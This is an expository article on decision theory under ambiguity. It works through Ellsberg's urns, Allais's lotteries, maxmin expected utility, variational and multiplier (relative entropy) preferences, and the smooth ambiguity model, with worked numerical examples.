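# Ambiguity-averse preferences over random variables: multiple priors, smooth ambiguity and rank-dependent theory in a two-stage setup

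## Bets with known and unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown probabilities. Decision theorists use "risk" for uncertainty with known probabilities, as at a roulette wheel, and "ambiguity" for uncertainty with unknown probabilities, as with the sales of a product that has no predecessor. Theories of ambiguity aversion use axioms and formulas to describe how a cautious person might rank bets that involve both. Most of these theories date from the 1980s or later, and they start from cases where an older theory, expected utility, fails.

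Under expected utility, a person assigns a utility u(x) to each sum of money x and ranks bets by their average utility, weighting each payoff's utility by its probability. A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has average utility ½u(100) + ½u(0). If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person prefers a sure $50 to the toss, which is how the theory accounts for caution about risk. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule for known probabilities from conditions on choice. Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to bets without stated probabilities. A person whose choices meet Savage's conditions acts as though every event had a definite (subjective) probability and uses those probabilities to average utility, and therefore treats ambiguity exactly like risk.

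The distinction between risk and ambiguity is usually named after the economist Frank Knight, which is a little unfair. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that Knight's 1921 book was about whether objective probabilities exist. Knight thought that people who lack objective probabilities still form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability. It was John Maynard Keynes who, in the same year, gave a formal account of beliefs that no number can represent.

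### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) started the modern literature with a thought experiment that challenges Savage's theory. Urn I contains 100 balls, of which an unknown number from 0 to 100 are red and the rest black. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn has the right colour, and nothing otherwise. Within either urn, most people do not mind whether they bet on red or on black. Yet most would rather bet on Urn II than on Urn I, whichever colour they are betting on.

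No probability fits both preferences. Let p be the person's probability of red from Urn I, and set u(100) = 1 and u(0) = 0, which expected utility allows because the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary. A bet on red is then worth ½ with Urn II and p with Urn I, so preferring Urn II implies p < ½. Preferring Urn II for black implies 1 − p < ½, so p > ½. Changing the prize doesn't affect this result, because the utilities cancel. The preferences therefore contradict the assumption that the person bases these choices on a single probability for each event. The minority who prefer Urn I for both colours also violate this assumption.

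Ellsberg's evidence came from informal, hypothetical questions put to colleagues, so it is poor evidence of how common the pattern is. But carelessness does not explain all the answers, because a number of people, including Savage, kept to their choices after Ellsberg had shown them the conflict with the axioms. Others, such as Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, did not violate the axioms. People who first see a sample of two balls from Urn I, one red and one black, are less reluctant to bet on it, but some reluctance remains, so the pattern does not require total ignorance. A simple rule of avoiding the worst payoff would not produce the pattern, because the worst payoff is $0 in all four bets. Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond to the quality of their information as well as to which event they think is more likely.

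Ellsberg used another urn to isolate the condition that fails. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| | Red (30) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, $0 in the first pair and $100 in the second, and the pairs are otherwise identical. These preferences therefore violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two bets share does not affect which is better. The shared payoff matters here because adding $100 on yellow gives the bet on black a known two-thirds chance of winning, but gives the bet on red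 an unknown chance anywhere from one third to one.

### Allais's lotteries

The economist Maurice Allais had already found a similar reversal in 1952, in a choice where all the odds were known. The amounts below, in millions of French francs, come from Mongin (2019), *The Allais paradox*. The outcomes are split into columns to show the common part.

| | Probability 0.89 | Probability 0.10 | Probability 0.01 |
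|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Allais held that very prudent people choose A over B and D over C. A is appealing because its prize is certain, and B's one-in-a-hundred chance of getting nothing seems important by comparison. With C or D a person will most likely get nothing anyway, and D offers a larger prize with a chance of winning only one percentage point lower.

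If the person maximises expected utility, the choice of A means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and taking 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). The choice of D over C means that 0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0). Taking 0.89 u(0) from both sides leaves the same inequality the other way round. No utility function will do, however curved.

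This refutes expected utility as a whole but doesn't show which of its conditions fails. Let L be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. A and B both give 100 with probability 0.89. With the remaining probability of 0.11, A gives a sure 100 and B gives L. C and D are the same as A and B, except that the common part is 0 instead of 100. Von Neumann–Morgenstern independence is the condition that if one lottery is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. Under independence, both choices therefore depend only on whether a sure 100 is better than L, so someone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Mongin notes that the argument also assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery with the same final odds. Someone who doesn't could make Allais's choices and still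 satisfy independence.

Allais offered the example as an argument about what a rational person may do, but later decision theorists mostly treated it as a fact about behaviour. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), 17 of 29 subjects chose as Allais had predicted.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides expected utility into three parts: a utility function, a probability function, and a rule that combines them by averaging. Ellsberg's choices conflict with the use of a single probability function, while Allais's conflict with the averaging rule, because the value of a lottery there cannot be linear in its known probabilities. Several well-known theories fix one of these problems but not the other.

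### A state, then a draw

Studying both faults at once requires a model with both known and unknown odds. The usual one comes from Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who in 1963 split uncertainty into two stages, a horse race with unknown odds and then a roulette spin with known odds. Laeven and Stadje (2023), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, keep the two stages but describe the bets differently. Let W be the set of states w, with unknown odds, and S the set of draws s, with known odds P. A random variable, or bet, is a function v(w,s) that gives a bounded money payoff for each state and draw. For a fixed state, it is an ordinary lottery over s. Anscombe and Aumann instead use acts, which assign a lottery directly to each state.

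Let w be the number of red balls in Ellsberg's Urn I, and let s be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The bet on red is the random variable that pays $100 if s is at most w/100 and nothing otherwise. If the urn contains 30 red balls, the bet pays when s is at most 0.30. The corresponding act maps each state w to the lottery that pays $100 with probability w/100.

To convert an act back into a random variable, Laeven and Stadje use the quantile function q(w,λ), the smallest sum t such that the lottery in state w pays t or less with probability at least λ, and set v(w,s) = q(w,s). With 30 red balls, the lottery pays nothing with probability 0.70, so q is $0 for λ up to 0.70 and $100 above it. The rebuilt bet therefore pays on draws above 0.70, whereas the original paid on draws up to 0.30, but both have the same odds in every state. An act thus corresponds to the class of all random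 variables that share its odds in each state. This correspondence is exact provided that S is rich enough to generate every lottery, as the unit interval is.

Converting bets to acts loses information about how their payoffs line up. Let the bet on black pay when s is above w/100. Someone who holds both the red and the black bet then gets $100 for certain. If both bets are rebuilt from their acts, again with 30 red balls, red pays on draws above 0.70 and black on draws above 0.30, so the pair pays $200 with probability 0.30, $100 with probability 0.40 and nothing with probability 0.30. The rebuilt bets are comonotonic, meaning that within a state they never move in opposite directions, so neither hedges the other. This makes no difference for ranking single bets, but it matters a good deal once a theory adds payoffs together.

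Objective bets and riskless bets are the two extremes. An objective bet has the same payoff distribution in every state, so it carries no ambiguity. For example, a bet on red from Urn II pays with probability ½ whatever is in Urn I. A riskless bet has a payoff that depends only on the state w, so it carries ambiguity but no known-odds risk. A contract that pays $1 for each red ball in Urn I would be riskless in this sense, even though its payoff is uncertain.

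The same bet can be classified differently depending on how the modeller defines the state. If the state is the composition of the urn, the bet on red from Urn I mixes ambiguity about the number of red balls with risk about which ball is drawn. Laeven and Stadje model some of their own urns this way, with a bet that pays $100 if a random number from 1 to 25 is no larger than the number of red balls among 25. If the state is instead the colour of the drawn ball, W has two members, red and black, the payoff does not depend on s, and the same bet is riskless. Laeven and Stadje illustrate this case with an urn whose balls are all the same unknown colour.

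The composition and colour models give the same answer for a person who applies expected utility to known odds and has a single probability Q over compositions. With utility running from 0 to 1, the bet is worth w/100 in state w of the composition model, and the average of w/100 under Q serves as the probability of red. The models no longer agree if the person treats a known 30% chance as though it were, say, 20%. This affects the bet's value in each state of the composition model, but the colour model contains no known chance to which it could apply. So it is worth checking what counts as the state whenever a theory is applied to an urn.

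### Rankings, axioms and the five shared conditions

All the theories start from a preference relation, a ranking of bets by "at least as good as". A bet v is strictly better than v′ if v is at least as good as v′ but v′ is not at least as good as v, and the two are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. An axiom is a condition on the ranking alone, without reference to utilities or probabilities, so one can test it against choices. A representation theorem links axioms to a formula. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, in the later form that Mongin uses, is the model for the rest. By this theorem, a ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies independence if and only if it orders lotteries by expected utility for some utility function u. Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore accept the formula, and a single violation of a necessary axiom,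 such as Allais's, refutes the formula.

Laeven and Stadje list five axioms that, apart from small technical differences, also appear in the main earlier theories. They first impose these axioms on bets with finitely many payoffs.

1. Weak order. Of any two bets, one is at least as good as the other, and the ranking is transitive.
2. Neutrality. Two bets with the same odds within every state are equally good.
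3. Continuity. A strict preference between two objective bets survives a small enough change in the distribution of either. Also, for any bet, the sums of money strictly better than it form an open set, and so do the sums strictly worse.
4. Dominance. If one objective bet has at least as high a probability as another of paying more than t, for every sum t, it is at least as good. If the probability is higher for some t, it is strictly better.
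5. Monotonicity. If the lottery that v yields in state w is at least as good as the one that v′ yields there, for every w, then v is at least as good as v′.

Neutrality lets a theorist move freely between random variables and acts. Monotonicity is a stronger assumption than it seems, though it looks the least controversial. Few would dispute it when each state yields a sure sum, but when states yield lotteries, it requires a person to judge each lottery by itself, regardless of what the other states would have yielded.

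The axioms also imply that every bet has a certainty equivalent, a sure sum as good as the bet. Suppose a bet's highest payoff is y. In each state a sure y is at least as good as the lottery there, by dominance, so y is at least as good as the bet, by monotonicity, and y + 1 is strictly better. Likewise, some sum is strictly worse. The sums strictly better than the bet and the sums strictly worse form two disjoint, non-empty open sets, which together cannot cover the number line. Some sum m therefore lies in neither, and by completeness m is as good as the bet. There is only one such m, because more money is strictly better. Certainty equivalents therefore rank all bets, ambiguous or not, on a single scale of money.

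Ellsberg's and Allais's choices are both compatible with the five axioms. The bet on red from Urn I has better odds than the bet from Urn II if Urn I contains more than 50 red balls and worse odds if it contains fewer, so monotonicity does not rank the two bets. Monotonicity does not rank the lotteries in Allais's pairs either, because neither lottery dominates the other.

The theories differ in how their axioms combine bets. In the multiple-priors theory of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, and in the variational preferences of Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini, the remaining axioms concern probability mixtures, in which a lottery with known odds decides which of two bets a person receives. These axioms allow Ellsberg's choices but require expected utility when the odds are known, which rules out Allais's choices. The smooth ambiguity theory of Peter Klibanoff, Marinacci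 and Sujoy Mukerji also uses expected utility within each state, and represents caution with a concave function of the resulting values. Laeven and Stadje instead state their remaining axioms on mixtures of the payoffs themselves, measured in utility, and the value of a bet no longer has to be linear in known probabilities. Their theory can accommodate both Ellsberg's and Allais's choices, but its axioms are harder to state.

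## Multiple priors and the ambiguity index

Allais's choices conflict with expected utility even when every probability is known, so a theory that keeps expected utility for known odds needs some defence. The usual defence is that independence is much more plausible with known odds than under ambiguity. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a person holds the bet on red or the bet on black from Urn I. The person wins with probability ½ whatever the urn contains, so mixing two bets with unknown odds has produced one with known odds. Someone who cares about the quality of information therefore has a reason to prefer the mixture to either bet. Mixing two known-odds lotteries has no such effect, since their odds were already known.

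Another argument is that attitudes to risk and ambiguity can be measured separately. If a person follows expected utility for known odds, choices among objective bets reveal the utility function u, and any further caution about Urn I must come from ambiguity. Let U(w) be the expected utility, under the known odds P, of the lottery that a bet yields in state w. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Wealth Effects*, explain that in a large class of theories the value of a bet is I(U), where I is a rule that turns the numbers U(w), one for each state, into a single number. Then u describes the person's attitude to risk, and I describes their attitude to ambiguity.

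### A set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, weakened independence just enough to allow a preference for randomizing between acts by coin toss. They kept weak order, continuity and monotonicity, and added two axioms.

- Uncertainty aversion: if two bets are equally good, any probability mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Certainty independence: one bet is better than another if and only if it is still better after a person mixes each, in the same proportion, with the same objective bet.

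Full independence would allow mixing with any bet at all, which would make the coin toss worthless. If red and black are equally good, their mixture would have to be as good as black mixed with black, which is just black. Mixing with an objective bet, by contrast, cannot hedge anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily, and so are less likely to reverse their preference. (Some theorists dispute that randomising helps at all if the coin lands before the ball is drawn.)

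The axioms hold if and only if the person ranks bets by

V = min over Q in C of E_Q[U],

where C is a closed convex set of probabilities on the states, or priors. This is maxmin expected utility. If C contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, and winning has utility 1 and losing 0, the bet on red from Urn I is worth 0.4. The bet on black is also worth 0.4, because the worst prior for black is the one with red at 0.6. Either bet on Urn II is worth 0.5. The coin toss between red and black gives ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for every prior q, so it is worth as much as Urn II.

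In the proof, certainty independence reduces to ordinary independence among objective bets, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives u. Every other bet is as good as some objective bet, whose utility defines I(U), and monotonicity ensures that I depends only on the list U. Mixing with an objective bet of utility zero shows that I(αU) = αI(U), and mixing with other objective bets shows that I(U + k) = I(U) + k for any constant k.

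Uncertainty aversion makes I concave. If two lists have equal value, the axiom implies that their half-and-half mixture is worth at least that value. If one list is worth less, we can add a constant to it until the values match, apply the axiom, and subtract half the constant from the mixture's value, which shows that the original mixture is worth at least the average of the two values. A concave function is the minimum of the linear functions that touch it from above. Monotonicity makes the weights in each linear function non-negative, and the rule for adding constants makes them sum to one, so each function is an expectation under some probability. C is the set of these probabilities, together with their averages and limits. It is unique unless the person is indifferent among all bets.

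Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that someone facing Urn I has too little information to form one prior, so they treat several as possible and, being cautious, judge each bet by the prior that is worst for it. They also note that if C is the set of distributions a statistician cannot rule out, the rule is Abraham Wald's 1950 minimax criterion, which judges a procedure by its largest expected loss. Schmeidler's earlier theory instead used a single non-additive probability, which might give 0.4 to red and 0.4 to black. The two theories agree if the non-additive probability is convex (its value for "A or B" plus its value for "A and B" is at least the sum of its values for A and for B) and C is the set of all ordinary probabilities that give every event at least as high a value as it does. But C need not have this form, so a set of priors can contain more information than the lowest probability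 of each event.

### From priors to penalties

Priors in C count in full and priors outside it are ignored, so with the set above, a 40% chance of red is a serious possibility but a 39% chance is not. Certainty independence produces this sharp cutoff. In *The Structure of Variational Preferences*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2014) state the axiom in a form that separates its two parts. If one bet is preferred to another when each has weight α in a mixture with the same objective bet, the preference survives a change in the objective bet, and also a change in the weight.

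The part about weights is open to doubt. Giving a bet a weight of one tenth, and $0 the remaining weight, shrinks the stake. Under maxmin expected utility with the set above, betting on red from Urn I is as good as a known 40% chance of the same prize, whether the prize is a car or a cup of coffee. But a person might reasonably pay a good deal to avoid ambiguity about the car and not bother to avoid it about the coffee.

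Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, therefore kept only the part about the objective bet. Under weak certainty independence, if one bet beats another when each has weight α in a mixture with an objective bet, it still does so when a different objective bet takes the place of the first, at the same weight. The rule I must still satisfy I(U + k) = I(U) + k, but no longer I(αU) = αI(U). Together with uncertainty aversion and the other conditions, this holds if and only if the person ranks bets by

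V = min over Q of { E_Q[U] + c(Q) }.

The ambiguity index c assigns each probability Q on the states a penalty between 0 and infinity. The person considers every Q, but one with a large penalty rarely determines the value of a bet. The index is convex. It is also lower semicontinuous, meaning that for every t, the probabilities with a penalty of at most t form a closed set. Its minimum is zero, because otherwise an objective bet would be worth more than its expected utility. Lowering c never raises the value of a bet, so c can be used to compare the ambiguity aversion of two people with the same u.

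The choices themselves put a floor under c. Let m be the certainty equivalent of a bet. Since V is a minimum, u(m) cannot exceed E_Q[U] + c(Q) for any Q, so c(Q) must be at least u(m) − E_Q[U]. This holds for every bet, and the smallest valid index is therefore

c*(Q) = the supremum over all bets of { u(m) − E_Q[U] }.

The ambiguity index assigns each probability Q a penalty, which is the largest amount by which the person values any bet above its expected utility under Q. The penalty is high if the person makes choices that would look rash to someone who believed Q.

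Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that there is also a largest index, d*, and that every convex, lower semicontinuous function between c* and d* represents the same choices. Take the priors from 0.4 to 0.6 again, let the state be the colour drawn, and suppose that every prize has utility between 0 and 1. Then d* is 0 on the interval and infinite outside it. Now consider a probability of red of 0.3. Relative to this probability, the person most overvalues the full bet on red, which is worth 0.4 to the person and 0.3 under this probability, so c* is only 0.1. This is enough to keep 0.3 from affecting the person's valuations, since 0.3 + 0.1 is no lower than 0.4. If utility has no upper or no lower bound, larger bets raise c* until it equals d*, and the index is unique.

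Several older rules are special cases. If c is 0 at one probability and infinite elsewhere, the rule is expected utility. If c is 0 on a closed convex set and infinite elsewhere, the rule is maxmin expected utility.

An index based on the Gini measure of concentration gives a version of the mean–variance rule from finance, which values a portfolio by its average payoff minus a multiple of its variance. The Gini measure is the average of (Q/P′)² under the reference belief P′, minus 1. Suppose utility is linear in money and c(Q) is θ/2 times this measure. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004) show in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* that V is then the mean minus 1/(2θ) times the variance, provided that no payoff exceeds the mean by more than θ.

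When payoffs exceed that limit, the mean–variance rule can rank less money above more. Their example has four equally likely states and θ = ½. A prospect that pays 1, 2, 3 and 4 scores 1.25 on mean minus variance, while one that pays 1, 2, 3 and 5 scores 0.5625, although it is never worse. Under the Gini index both are worth 1.625, because the worst belief gives probability ¾ to the lowest payoff, ¼ to the next and nothing to the top two. This satisfies monotonicity, which requires only that the second prospect not be ranked below the first.

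### Relative entropy

The most widely used index comes from economists' work on robust control, which seeks policies that perform tolerably even if the underlying model is somewhat wrong. In 2001 Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed multiplier preferences, for which c(Q) = θR(Q‖P′), where R(Q‖P′) is relative entropy, the average under Q of log(Q/P′). Relative entropy is zero if Q equals P′, grows as Q departs from P′, and is infinite if Q assigns positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P′.

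With this index the minimum has a closed form. Suppose W is finite, and define

Z = E_P′[exp(−U/θ)] and Q*(w) = P′(w) exp(−U(w)/θ) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes Q* a probability. Since log Q*(w) = log P′(w) − U(w)/θ − log Z, the relative entropy of any Q with respect to Q* is

R(Q‖Q*) = R(Q‖P′) + E_Q[U]/θ + log Z.

Multiplying by θ and rearranging gives

E_Q[U] + θR(Q‖P′) = −θ log Z + θR(Q‖Q*).

The left side is what the person minimises. On the right only the last term depends on Q, and it is never negative and reaches zero only at Q = Q*. So

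V = −θ log E_P′[exp(−U/θ)],

and Q* is the worst belief. It is an exponentially tilted copy of the reference belief, with extra probability on states where the bet does badly. A smaller θ tilts it more. As θ grows, the tilt disappears and V approaches expected utility under P′.

For the bet on red from Urn I, let the state be the colour drawn, with utility 1 or 0, P′ giving each colour ½, and θ = 1. Then Z = ½(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.684 and V = −log 0.684, or about 0.380. The worst belief gives red a probability of about 0.269, which is also the bet's expected utility under that belief, and adding the penalty of about 0.111 gives 0.380. By symmetry the bet on black is worth the same, and both are worth less than a bet on Urn II, which is worth 0.5. Multiplier preferences therefore allow Ellsberg's two-urn choices, as a set of priors does.

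The two rules respond differently to a change in the stake. The table shows the value of the same bet when winning has a utility of 0.1, 1 or 10, along with its discount from the value at even odds.

| Utility of winning | Value at even odds | Priors from 0.4 to 0.6 | Entropy, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 (20% less) | 0.0488 (2.5% less) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 (20% less) | 0.380 (24% less) |
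| 10 | 5 | 4 (20% less) | 0.693 (86% less) |

With a set of priors, the discount is a fixed share of the stake. With entropy, it almost vanishes for small stakes, where V is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ. The values in the entropy column violate certainty independence. At a stake of 1, a known 39% chance of winning is better than the bet on red, since 0.39 exceeds 0.380. Mixing each with a nine-tenths chance of nothing reverses the order, because the known bet is then worth 0.039 and the bet on red 0.0488.

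As the last row shows, a θ that looks sensible for modest stakes can imply extreme caution for large ones. Because half the reference probability lies on losing, Z is never below ½, so V can never exceed θ log 2 (0.693 here), however large the prize. At a stake of 10, this person would rather have a known 7% chance of winning than a bet whose odds they guess to be even.

The scale in the table is utility, not money, which matters for tests. Weak certainty independence implies that caution stays the same when a person gains equal utility in every state, which is equivalent to gaining equal money in every state only if u is linear. Baillon and Placido (2019) tested experimentally whether ambiguity aversion stays constant in this way. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that about 60% of the subjects had risk attitudes that did not vary with wealth, and that the risk-averse among them mostly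 became more ambiguity-averse as they became richer. A risk-averse person with variational preferences cannot do this, because extra wealth flattens utility and so shrinks the utility differences at stake.

The choice of state also affects the entropy value. If the state is instead the number of red balls, and P′ gives equal probability to every number from 0 to 100, the probability of red is still ½. But U(w) = w/100 varies less than a utility of 1 or 0, so V rises from 0.380 to about 0.458. The multiple-priors value is 0.4 in either model, provided that the priors on compositions imply probabilities of red from 0.4 to 0.6.

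### An axiom for entropy

Savage's sure-thing principle singles out relative entropy among the ambiguity indices of variational preferences. The published version of *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows that a variational preference is a multiplier preference if it also satisfies this principle for events in W. The theorem requires at least three disjoint events that matter to the person's choices, and a technical continuity condition. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini had doubted that any behaviourally meaningful axiom would single out relative entropy, and compared it to the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use because it is easy to work with.

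The sure-thing principle makes the value of a bet separable across states, so the person ranks bets by an average E_P′[g(U)] for some increasing function g. Uncertainty aversion makes g concave. Under weak certainty independence, raising U by the same constant k in every state never changes the ranking. This requires g(x + k) = a(k)g(x) + b(k) for all x and k, and the only increasing concave solutions are, up to scale and level, g(x) = x and g(x) = −exp(−x/θ). The exponential gives the closed form derived above, and hence relative entropy. Any other measure of distance between probabilities violates the sure-thing principle.

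The drawback of the principle is that the usual choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn violate it. If the state is the colour drawn, every bet is riskless, and a multiplier preference ranks riskless bets exactly as expected utility would with a more curved utility function, so it cannot produce those choices. It can produce them if the state is the number of black balls. The bets on red and on "black or yellow" then have objective probabilities of winning and keep their full value, while the other two bets lose some value because their probabilities of winning vary with the state.

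The same fact explains why known-odds bets are useful for measurement. Strzalecki (2008), in an earlier draft of the paper, compares two people. Person A has utility x for x dollars and θ = 1. Person B has utility −exp(−x) and no concern about ambiguity (θ infinite). They rank all riskless bets identically. If both think the colours equally likely, each would exchange a $1 bet on red from Urn I, with the colour as the state, for a sure $0.38. On Urn II, A values the same bet at $0.50 and B still values it at $0.38. Known-odds bets thus identify u, and the extra discount on Urn I then identifies θ. θ is in units of utility, so doubling u doubles θ.

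### Belief or taste

Theorists disagree about what the index measures. Maccheroni and colleagues describe c as capturing ambiguity attitudes, which makes it a taste, like risk aversion. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe C as the set of priors that a badly informed person considers possible, which makes it a belief. Strzalecki reads θ as the degree of trust in the reference belief. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* bases the penalty on a probability on its distance from a set of models that the person has explicitly formulated. On this view, c measures the fear that all of those models are wrong, and a lower index means more fear.

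Choices alone may not separate a person's beliefs from their caution. Suppose one person thinks the chance of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and values each bet by its worst case. Another thinks it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, but gives weight ¾ to the worst case and ¼ to the best. This weighted rule is α-maxmin expected utility, which Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, interprets as a contest between a cautious self and an adventurous one. The second person values the bet on red at ¾ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0.7 = 0.4, the same as the first. The two agree on every bet about the colour, even though the second has wider beliefs and is less cautious.

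Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002) propose to define perceived ambiguity by choices anyway. They keep only the preferences between two bets that still hold when both are mixed with any third bet, in any proportion. These are the rankings the person is sure of, and a set of priors represents them. One bet is surely better than another if it has higher expected utility under every prior in the set. For both of the people above, this method gives the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The definition is consistent, but it overrides the second person's own account of what is possible.

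For variational preferences with bounded utility, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues connect this definition to the smallest index, c*, and the largest, d*. The index c* captures the attitude to uncertainty, while d* captures perceived uncertainty, since the probabilities to which d* gives a finite penalty form, up to closure, the set of priors that Ghirardato and colleagues define. When utility is unbounded, c* and d* are the same function, so a single index captures both attitude and perceived uncertainty.

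Evidence from outside a single set of choices could help separate belief from taste in c, because a belief should respond to information and a taste should carry over from one urn to the next. A two-ball sample made Ellsberg's respondents less wary of Urn I, which suggests that part of what c measures responds to information, but the wariness that remained could reflect either belief or taste.

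## The smooth ambiguity model and when it matches an ambiguity index

An ambiguity index mixes what a person believes with how cautious the person is. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed a formula with a separate term for each. The person considers several probability models p of the states and gives each a weight μ(p), which measures how likely that model is to be the right one. Let U_p be the expected utility of a bet under model p. The person ranks bets by

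V = g⁻¹(E_μ[g(U_p)]),

where g is an increasing function. The inverse g⁻¹ only puts the answer back on the utility scale and doesn't affect the ranking. If g is linear, the person averages the models and behaves like any expected utility maximiser. If g is concave, the person dislikes variation in U_p across models, much as a person with concave u dislikes variation in money. On the authors' reading, μ describes information, u the attitude to risk, and g the attitude to ambiguity.

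Suppose that Urn I contains either 30 or 70 red balls out of 100, and that the person thinks the two equally likely. If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, the bet on red has an expected utility of 0.3 under one model and 0.7 under the other. With g(x) = −exp(−x/θ), the bet is worth 0.480 if θ = 1 and 0.3675 if θ = 0.1. As θ falls towards zero, the value approaches 0.3, the expected utility under the worst model, so maxmin expected utility is the limiting case of extreme caution. The bet on black is worth the same by symmetry. Either bet on Urn II has an expected utility of 0.5 under both models, so it is worth 0.5 for any g. Any strictly concave g therefore produces Ellsberg's two-urn choices.

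Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions. First, people use expected utility, with utility function u, for lotteries with known odds. Second, they also use expected utility to rank second-order acts, whose payoff depends on which model is right, with weights μ and a utility function v that may differ from u. Third, a bet is as good as the second-order act that pays, under each model, the bet's certainty equivalent under that model. This certainty equivalent is u⁻¹(U_p), so the bet is worth E_μ[v(u⁻¹(U_p))], and g is v applied to u⁻¹. It is concave exactly when v is more concave than u. Ambiguity aversion is then extra risk aversion about which model is right. For example, someone who estimates a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed may act more cautiously than if that 20% chance were known.

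The separation matters most to economists who want to vary information or ambiguity aversion while holding the other fixed. Suppose an employer and a worker have the same information about how effort affects output, but the worker is more averse to ambiguity. With sets of priors, the natural approach is to give the worker a larger set, but a larger set could also mean that the worker knows less. If the set represents only information, both parties must have the same extreme caution. In the smooth model, an economist can keep μ the same for both and give the worker a more concave g.

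### A penalty on beliefs about models

With exponential g, V has the closed form of multiplier preferences, except that models take the place of states. The entropy duality derived for those preferences therefore applies directly:

V = min over ν of { E_ν[U_p] + θR(ν‖μ) },

where ν is any alternative set of weights on the models. With θ = 0.1, the worst weights in the example give 0.982 to the 30-red model. Expected utility under these weights is 0.307, and the penalty of 0.060 brings the value to 0.3675 before rounding.

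This is a variational preference with ambiguity index c. Each ν implies a single probability Q on the states, the average of the models under ν. Several weightings may imply the same Q, so c(Q) is θ times the smallest R(ν‖μ) among them. If no weighting implies Q, c(Q) is infinite. In the example, a 40% chance of red requires a weight of ¾ on the 30-red model, so its penalty is 0.131 if θ = 1. A 29% chance of red has an infinite penalty because no average of 0.3 and 0.7 produces it. The index is thus infinite outside a set of priors, as in the multiple-priors model, but varies within the set.

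Variational preferences are shift-invariant, so adding k to utility in every state adds k to V. The smooth model can therefore be variational only if g is linear or exponential, as in Strzalecki's theorem, or if a single model has all the weight. Klibanoff and colleagues call the exponential case constant ambiguity aversion. With g = log and positive utilities, ambiguity lowers the value of a bet less when the person is better off. The bet with expected utilities 0.3 and 0.7 is worth their geometric mean, 0.458, which is 0.042 below the average. If every state gains one unit of utility, the expected utilities become 1.3 and 1.7 and the bet is worth 1.487, only 0.013 below the average.

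A penalty still exists for g = log, but it changes with the level of utility. Jensen's inequality gives

V = min over ν of { E_ν[U_p] × exp(R(μ‖ν)) }.

The penalty multiplies expected utility, so for a given pessimistic ν it is larger, in units of utility, when the bet is better. The gift therefore moves the worst weights back towards μ. In the example, they are 0.7 and 0.3 before the gift and about 0.57 and 0.43 after it.

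Cerreia Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty averse preferences*, found the family that contains all these cases. They drop the requirement of shift-invariance and keep completeness, transitivity, monotonicity and convexity (Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion). With expected utility for known odds and a continuity condition, the representation is

V = inf over Q of G(E_Q[U], Q),

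where G increases with its first argument. Variational preferences are the case G(t, Q) = t + c(Q). Every smooth preference with concave g also belongs to the family. A separate number for each Q no longer suffices, since G assigns each Q a whole curve showing how costly it is at each level of utility. Estimating that from data would take far more choices than estimating an index c, so the result is more useful for seeing how the theories relate than as a model to apply.

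### Recovering the weights from choices

Separating μ from g is of little use unless both can be identified, and a single price can't identify them. The person above, with models at 0.3 and 0.7 and θ = 0.1, values the bet on red at 0.3675, and so does someone with models at 0.2 and 0.8 and θ of about 0.293. Klibanoff and colleagues identify μ and g from choices among second-order acts, which are bets on which probability model is true, but people rarely get to make such bets outside a laboratory.

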